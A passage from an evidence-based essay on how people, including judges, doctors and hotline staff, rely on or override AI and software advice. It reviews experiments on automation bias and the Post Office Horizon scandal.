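In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while participants without rewards or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they weren't just more suspicious of all advice. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell which made the difference.

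### How accurate the chatbot has to be

These figures allow a rough estimate of when access to a chatbot helps. Suppose that it is right on a share *q* of the questions, and that people behave as they did in the first experiment. They will then solve this percentage of the puzzles:

71.0 × *q* + 31.5 × (1 − *q*)

This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when

*q* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5

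or about 36%. People therefore gain from having the chatbot as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. They gained in the experiment itself, where a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised accuracy to about 51%. If it had been right 90% of the time, they would have solved about 67%.

The third experiment allows the same calculation for people with and without rewards and feedback.

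| | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with rewards and feedback needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it, because they did much better on their own. They solved 63.3% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was right half the time, no better than the 64.2% they solved without one. The break-even figures from the third experiment are rough, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

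The calculation also assumes that people wouldn't change their behaviour if the chatbot got better or worse. They probably would if they could see its mistakes, and someone who knew that it was right only a third of the time would presumably stop asking. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the break-even point depends on how believable they are. If the chatbot had said that the ball cost $40, hardly anyone would have believed it, and the break-even point would have been much lower.

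Shaw and Nave had to force GPT-4o to make these mistakes. Today's models would rarely get such puzzles wrong, so asking one would be a good way to get the right answer.

### Whether "surrender" is the right word

Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender when someone consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer. By this measure, people surrendered in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted it and got bad advice. But an answer doesn't show how someone reached it. One person might read the chatbot's explanation carefully and be convinced by it, yet still be wrong. That person tried to check the advice and failed, which is hardly surrender. Another might copy a right answer without reading the explanation. This is surrender by Shaw and Nave's own definition, but their measure doesn't count it.

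The word "surrender" also suggests that people gave up something they should have kept. But someone who solves 46% of the puzzles alone would do better by following a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and a preemptionist would recommend doing so. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

People could still check the advice. When they were given small rewards and some feedback, they rejected twice as much bad advice. Before that, they had apparently decided that the puzzles weren't worth the effort because solving them earned nothing extra.

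More troublingly, the quality of the advice had little effect on whether people followed it. In the first experiment, they followed right advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With rewards and feedback, the gap grew to about 35 points. If a chatbot got worse after an update, people who behaved like those in the first experiment would mostly keep following it and feel just as sure.

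Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes some users as handing their thinking to "what they see as an all-knowing machine". The experiments don't show that users saw AI this way. People who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice, but someone can trust a chatbot's arithmetic over her own without thinking it knows everything.

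### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants got six difficult questions about films, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

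In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult an AI declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had prepared in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

People in another experiment also reported how confident they were. Access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

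Some participants in this experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If we treat this as a probability, answering was sensible by their own estimate, but they were right only 17% of the time. People without AI had an average confidence of 37.7 and still answered about four questions in five, which suggests that many people dislike saying "I don't know" even without AI.

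Stakes had a larger effect in the next experiment, where the researchers reminded people of them before every question. People with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, asked for advice less often and got 16% right instead of 11%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, as AI summaries do above search results. Without stakes, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they saw no AI answer.

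Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI would fail. They asked about minor visual details that people rarely write about online, so a language model has little to learn from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Stronger models often answered most of them correctly, although all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

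Following good advice is usually sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues wanted a case in which following advice wasn't. They conclude that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped declining to answer. This goes too far, because whether it is sensible to rely on a source depends on what you know about it beforehand. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has some reason to believe one about a uniform. A person who looks something up in an encyclopedia also stops saying "I don't know", and that isn't considered a sign of poor judgement. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a human adviser who gives the same wrong answers, or with an AI that admits to being unsure.

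Still, 76 is a lot of confidence in a chatbot's memory of minor film details. A careful person could repeat the chatbot's answer while remaining unsure of it, but most participants don't seem to have done that.

### Does showing its reasoning make a machine more persuasive?

Many chatbots now display reasoning steps, or a summary of them, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these steps encourage users to see the system as a thinker, and so as something they could hand a judgement to. But seeing a system as a thinker isn't enough to make anyone defer to it, just as we wouldn't ask most adults to calculate a drug dose. Users also have to believe that the system knows more than they do, so the paper doesn't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. It also warns that users who see a system do one task well may assume it is competent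 at others. The displayed steps may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

The paper offers no experiment of its own, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a relevant one in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 high-school graduates an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them to check, and asked whether each answer was right. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Half of the answers were correct, but people judged 57.3% correct when they saw only the answer and 64.5% when they also saw the full reasoning.

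Palod and colleagues' detailed results don't really support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from about 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed at about 54%. People accepted somewhat more of the wrong answers, about 58%, when they saw an argument written only to defend the answer. When they saw arguments on both sides, they accepted about 47% of the wrong answers and 68% of the right ones. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

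Seeing a model's reasoning can only help people who notice when it is bad. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this by putting errors into the reasoning that people saw. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who missed an error often kept trusting the model.

### Trust and checking

Surveys of trust in AI don't measure whether people check its advice. The students in Skitka's study gave the aid a mediocre rating but followed it anyway. *PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested an interface that helps readers compare an AI's claims about research papers with the evidence. Its 26 participants said they trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but they didn't rely on the AI significantly less. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance.

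Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, compared people's trust with their behaviour. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right half the time. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

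Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. Some of those who always checked wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. People who trust chatbots more therefore seem to check them less, but *PaperTrail* suggests lowering people's trust won't necessarily change what they do.

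People who checked the AI's advice with another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who checked it by searching the web didn't. People agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its manner was warmer. Yazan and colleagues paid participants for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they got it right, so participants had little incentive to check carefully.

In real conversations, people are more sceptical of AI than the critics' charge suggests. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify how people replied to chatbots in two large collections of conversations. They found 368,644 replies to answers that the user could have checked or disputed. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or said the answer was wrong.

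This figure leaves out people who checked elsewhere or stopped replying. It also counts people who asked "Are you sure?", which is a weak check because the same machine answers. Doubt was unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. This resembles the split that Yazan and colleagues found between people who always check and people who never do.

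Chatbots don't make it easy to check their answers. Biswas and Lin found language that appeals to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their automatic search for such language picks up many false matches, so the true gap is smaller, though still large. Even when people have a link, they may not use it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

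### Which signs of infallibility appear

People often don't check what a machine tells them. The students in Skitka's study ignored gauges on the same screen, and many of Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle they might have solved with a little more thought. But this is far from universal. In the time-pressure experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Failing to check is weak evidence of faith in a machine, as the example of the shopkeeper with his calculator showed.

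The evidence that people allow for error is weaker. A person can allow for error in her own beliefs by admitting that she is unsure or getting a second opinion. Marcoccia's participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had AI, and their confidence more than doubled. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, more bad advice didn't noticeably lower people's confidence. But some of Yazan's participants looked for a second opinion every time. Many people, but not all, therefore show this sign of treating AI advice as infallible.

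People lose trust in a machine after they learn of its mistakes, so the clearest sign that they treat it as infallible is mostly absent. Dietvorst's participants abandoned a model that performed better than they did, which is close to the opposite of treating it as infallible. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as much bad advice when they were offered rewards and told which of their answers were wrong. They still followed about 58% of the bad advice, but this includes advice they received before they had caught the chatbot in a mistake, and they had only seven questions to learn from.

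Most people in these experiments therefore did not treat AI advice as literally infallible. The participants were mainly students and people recruited online, who had little at stake and no employer telling them to use the AI, so professionals may behave differently.

The loss of trust depended on people finding out about the mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after each forecast, and Shaw and Nave told some of theirs whether each answer was right. Outside a laboratory, someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot and puts it in an essay may never find out. She can then keep trusting the chatbot through many mistakes, even if she would have stopped after noticing one.

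## Whether professionals and officials follow the machine

Judges, social workers and doctors have more at stake than someone solving puzzles online, and they know more about the task. Most of them can also reject the software's recommendations. American judges do this so often that risk scores have reduced jail populations less than some people hoped. But doctors in trials have followed a lot of wrong advice.

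### Judges who overrule the score

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. If judges had always followed the score's recommendations, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. It actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without requiring money bail.

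Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations up to 66% of the time. Those recommendations came from the county's pretrial services department, so distrust of software probably doesn't fully explain why the judges departed from them.

Kentucky's judges did respond to the software, though. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases where judges received an explicit recommendation with cases where they didn't. For borderline defendants, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. This is consistent with the small overall rise, because a recommendation can sway an undecided judge without changing the mind of one who has already decided.

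Virginia's judges also followed risk scores only some of the time. In the early 2000s the state introduced the scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that courts could keep the lowest-risk among them out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores fell just either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. These defendants are otherwise much alike, so a sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative got one, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

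The judges were especially reluctant to follow the scores for young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had always followed the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by four. Overall, the scores changed which nonviolent offenders went to prison but not how many, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

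Not all of these departures were mistakes. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to offend again and still think he deserves less punishment. But in the courts where the scores seemed to matter most, sentences for Black defendants became harsher relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

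### Whether overruling the software helped

Bail is a better setting than sentencing for testing judges' departures from software recommendations, because the law allows fewer reasons to depart. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. These judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of the software's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Because the software seldom recommended detention, judges overrode it to detain defendants about as often as to release them.

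To find out whether overrides help, researchers have to compare each judge with the software at the same release rate. Otherwise a strict judge would look good just because she jailed more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or get arrested. The software would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides made things worse.

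The software's 80 include some people whom the judge jailed, so the selective labels problem arises again. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's roughly random assignment of cases. Some judges released more of the software's 80 than others did. Suppose that 13% of those released got into trouble under judges who released 80% of such a group, and 14% under judges who released 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 15%, or 12 of the 80 people.

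By this method, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of its usual level. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

Judges in this city generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so the successful judges didn't learn more by talking to defendants. The report included facts that the software ignored, such as signs of mental illness or homelessness, and the successful judges seem to have picked out the ones that mattered. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone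 had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

Some of the harsh overrides may not have been deliberate. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay his bail, so a judge who expected him to pay would appear to have overruled the software. They tested other explanations, such as judges caring more about violent crime than missed court dates, and got similar results.

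Banning overrides would therefore improve most of these judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. Exempting the best judges would be hard because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. A ban also wouldn't make sense everywhere, because in the Wisconsin bail trial the score did worse than the judge.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

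In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the software marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation. Staff could still close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

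For a time the software showed some wrong scores because its database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. They studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the software arrived, leaving out those the law required staff to investigate.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the software marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations of these underestimated cases led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others, so staff were apparently responding to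 real problems in these families.

The 57% figure is harder to interpret. Staff investigated about 45% of cases overall, so they may have investigated some of the wrongly marked families because of the label. But most of the scoring errors were small, and a family that narrowly missed the threshold might well have deserved an investigation anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues had to rely on past records because assigning wrong scores at random would have been unethical with real children.

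The staff didn't ignore the software either. They investigated 71% of the cases that met its true threshold for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before they had the software.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped the staff. They had heard the call and could open the same records the software used, so they could see a parent's history even when the score's calculation had a zero in its place. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so people hired after the software arrived might do worse. But the experienced staff apparently didn't realise that the software had a fault, although they corrected individual scores. Discovering the fault would have required somebody to notice a pattern across many cases, and each screener saw only her own cases.

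Officials may also accept advice when it fits their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands, in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by asking people to assess teachers and giving them a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. They may have followed both too readily, so the result doesn't show that they ignored algorithms.

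In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that Dutch people often stereotype negatively. Whether the prediction came from a machine or a person again made no significant difference. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc didn't find this pattern when they ran the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. A scandal had just broken over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that it had made civil servants more alert to bias. This seems plausible, but they had no results from before the scandal, and civil servants might never have shown the pattern.

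### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors have done much worse than the hotline staff. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes the best-known experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

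| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the radiologists still gave a different rating about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply copying it. But when it was wrong, even the very experienced ones got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made up the AI product and chose how often it would err, so the figures don't measure how often software misleads radiologists in a hospital.

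In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine people who read brain scans with and without AI, the AI's mistakes swayed all but the most experienced readers. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the percentages are imprecise.

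Newer trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got its real recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

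Specialists marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors given the altered recommendations also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

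The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than this. Half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups of doctors did equally well on the others, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still.

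But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may exist because the good recommendations helped one group, not because the bad ones harmed the other. Other research suggests that bad advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below its baseline. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the AI had relied on didn't significantly protect them.

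*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to make doctors less likely to follow wrong AI advice. 72 doctors with AI training each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Some doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but with so few doctors the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

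The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so the doctors may have been deferring to a second machine instead of thinking harder. That would still help patients if the models make different mistakes, but it might not help with a mistake that comes from something they all learned in training. An error that researchers insert into one model's advice is comparatively easy for the other models to catch.

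Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial published in 2024, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access would have done much better if they had adopted its answers.

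The doctors in the Pakistani trial received finished recommendations for each case, which may explain why the 2024 result seems to contradict that trial. A doctor who has to question a chatbot herself may ask about one symptom and never see its overall diagnosis. She may also trust her own diagnosis too much to change it. These results don't show that doctors generally trust AI too much or too little, because the same doctor could reject a good diagnosis in one case and accept a bad one in another.

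### Police officers and software agents

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee because facial recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that police replaced slow, expensive investigation with quick advice from an "oracular computer program".

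It isn't clear how much the police did to confirm the match before seeking Lipps's arrest. The software's manufacturer said trained officers must corroborate a match independently. A basic check of where Lipps had been might have cleared her. The local police chief said his department had relied partly on a partner agency's use of AI. If each agency assumed the other had checked the match, Lipps could have been jailed without anyone believing the software was infallible.

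Vagle lists several similar arrests and calls their frequency unnerving. But we hear about such cases because something went wrong. Without knowing how many matches the police investigated and rejected, we can't say how often officers follow the software blindly. Mistaken eyewitnesses can also lead to wrongful arrests, so a fair comparison would need error rates for both the software and eyewitnesses.

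There is better data on how people supervise AI agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic studied its use in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to The Decoder, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

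Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that some users may only have been adjusting the settings to suit them. People who dislike the agent are also less likely to reach their 750th session. The summary *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that experienced users interrupted Claude more often than newer users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

These users may have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. That could be better supervision, since a programmer who has to approve a hundred harmless commands may stop reading them. But the figures don't measure whether people interrupted the agent at the right moments, or how many of its mistakes they missed.

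For many users the choice has since become less important. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a separate program called a classifier screens the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Large businesses still have to turn it on themselves. A user who never changes the default now delegates most approvals without having built up any trust first.

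### Why some people follow and others don't

The difference between judges and doctors is partly due to the kind of question they face. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will come back to court, so a judge can always tell herself that this defendant is different. A radiologist who disagrees with the software about a shadow on a scan is more likely to wonder what she has missed.

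People also resist wrong advice better when they have other information at hand. The hotline staff heard the caller and could read the family's records. Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram and a suggestion about it, and it is hard to judge a shadow independently once someone has said it looks suspicious. People defer more as advice gets harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But other information helps only if someone looks at it, as the Lipps case shows.

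A heavy workload makes this less likely. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany, some of whom said they were more at risk of accepting an AI's suggestions because their field is so broad and they have few colleagues to consult on the spot. But busy people don't always defer to the machine. The bail judges had only a few minutes per case and still often overruled the software, since following a hunch takes no longer than following a score. Time pressure mainly discourages checking, and people who don't check may rely on either the machine or their own first impression.

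Whether officials follow the software also depends on which mistakes they are blamed for. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, her opponents can use it against her at the next election, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have been harmless. She therefore has a reason to detain people whom the software rates as safe, which may help explain why Kentucky's release rate rose so little.

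A recommendation can reduce this pressure by giving the judge a way to justify the decision. Albright thinks recommendations of leniency had an effect in Kentucky because they made mistakes less damaging for the judge. Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders that allowed longer sentences for those at high risk but not shorter ones for those at low risk, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac raise the possibility that a low score gave judges a "political shield" if the person offended again. Judges may instead have learned from the scores that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

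Elections provide stronger evidence that blame affects how judges use software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual habits shortly afterwards. The software had not become more accurate in that time, so the judges were probably protecting themselves from blame. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, which suggests that public scrutiny led judges to follow the software more often without improving their decisions.

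Professionals also differ in how often they find out that the machine was wrong. In July 2025 the US federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion that contained made-up quotations and referred to a case that apparently didn't exist. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) cites the opinion as an example of the errors language models introduce into legal work. Such errors are easy to expose because the losing side's lawyers have a strong reason to check the citations. A radiologist who accepts a false "all clear" may not hear about it for years, if at all.

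### Whether professionals think the machine infallible

Judges do not generally treat machines as infallible, contrary to what critics claim. They overruled the software on a large scale, and Virginia's judges relied on it less over time. The evidence from bail even suggests that most judges would have made fewer mistakes if they had deferred to the software more.

Doctors' behaviour fits the charge of treating AI as infallible better than their statements do. Most of the German trainees had seen an AI invent facts or references. One said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer, but three admitted that an AI had come close to influencing them strongly. The doctors in Pakistan had just taken a course on evaluating AI critically, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Like the students with the flight simulator, these doctors could know that the machine makes mistakes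 and still fail to spot one.

None of the medical trials followed doctors for long after they discovered an error, so there is little evidence on whether doctors keep trusting a system that has failed them. Outside medicine, people seem to react once a failure becomes public. Judge Neals withdrew his opinion, and the West Fargo police changed their policies on AI after the Lipps case. Their chief called what had happened "a few errors", and the department apologised for any damage to the community's trust but not to Lipps.

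## Institutions that treated computer output as beyond question

An institution can treat a computer as infallible even if everyone who works there knows it makes mistakes. This happens when the rule is that the computer's output stands unless the person affected proves it wrong, and that person has no practical way to do so. Officials who apply the rule may doubt the output, but their doubts don't change the outcome.

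The British Post Office treated computer output as beyond question for about 15 years. It prosecuted people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Horizon was ordinary software that only had to keep accounts correctly. It wasn't AI, and it didn't learn from data or predict anything.

### How Horizon's shortfalls led to convictions

The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. They entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

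Some shortfalls came from theft or honest mistakes, but others came from faults in the software. In 2015 a worker at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't close, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. According to Horizon, the branch should then have had £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

The Post Office expected sub-postmasters to make up shortfalls with their own money. Their contract made them liable only for losses caused by carelessness or error, but in practice they had to pay unless they could show they weren't at fault. Some who couldn't pay declared cash they didn't have so they could open the next morning. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

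Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, was following instructions from the Post Office's helpline when a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. To avoid prison, she pleaded guilty to false accounting. In return, the Post Office dropped the theft charge, on condition that she also repaid the money and didn't blame Horizon.

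A doubtful Horizon figure could therefore seem more credible at every stage. Paying the shortfall looked like accepting the debt, and hiding it looked dishonest. If a sub-postmaster pleaded guilty, the Post Office could cite the conviction as more evidence that Horizon was right.

The Post Office could investigate and prosecute cases itself, without the police. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 incorrect prosecutions, though other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, brought some of them.

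### Why defendants couldn't get the evidence

To show that a shortfall was false, a sub-postmaster needed the full record of her branch's transactions and a list of Horizon's known faults, both of which Fujitsu held. Sub-postmasters could print only limited reports, and the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu covered a limited number of requests for the full data each year. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems. For years the Post Office also wrongly denied that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely.

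In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had called the helpline 91 times about it, and he represented himself in court because he couldn't afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, it was up to him to show they were wrong. He couldn't, so he had to pay the shortfall and £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

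Even a defendant with an expert witness could be convicted. Before her trial in 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more Horizon data and argued that it would be unfair to go ahead without it, but the trial went ahead. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer hoped that the result would deter other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

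In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence in its trials without disclosing faults he knew about in Horizon. The Post Office soon stopped most prosecutions that relied on Horizon, but it didn't tell the people it had already convicted. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams concluded in July 2025 that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors. Williams wrote that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

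By these accounts, the Post Office showed all three signs of treating a machine as infallible. It often didn't check shortfalls against the full data, it gave sub-postmasters no effective way to correct them, and it kept defending Horizon after people had found faults in it. Some of its own staff, however, didn't believe Horizon was infallible.

The sub-postmasters eventually won in court. Alan Bates led 555 of them in a lawsuit, and in 2019 the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

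### Why a mostly reliable system can still be poor evidence

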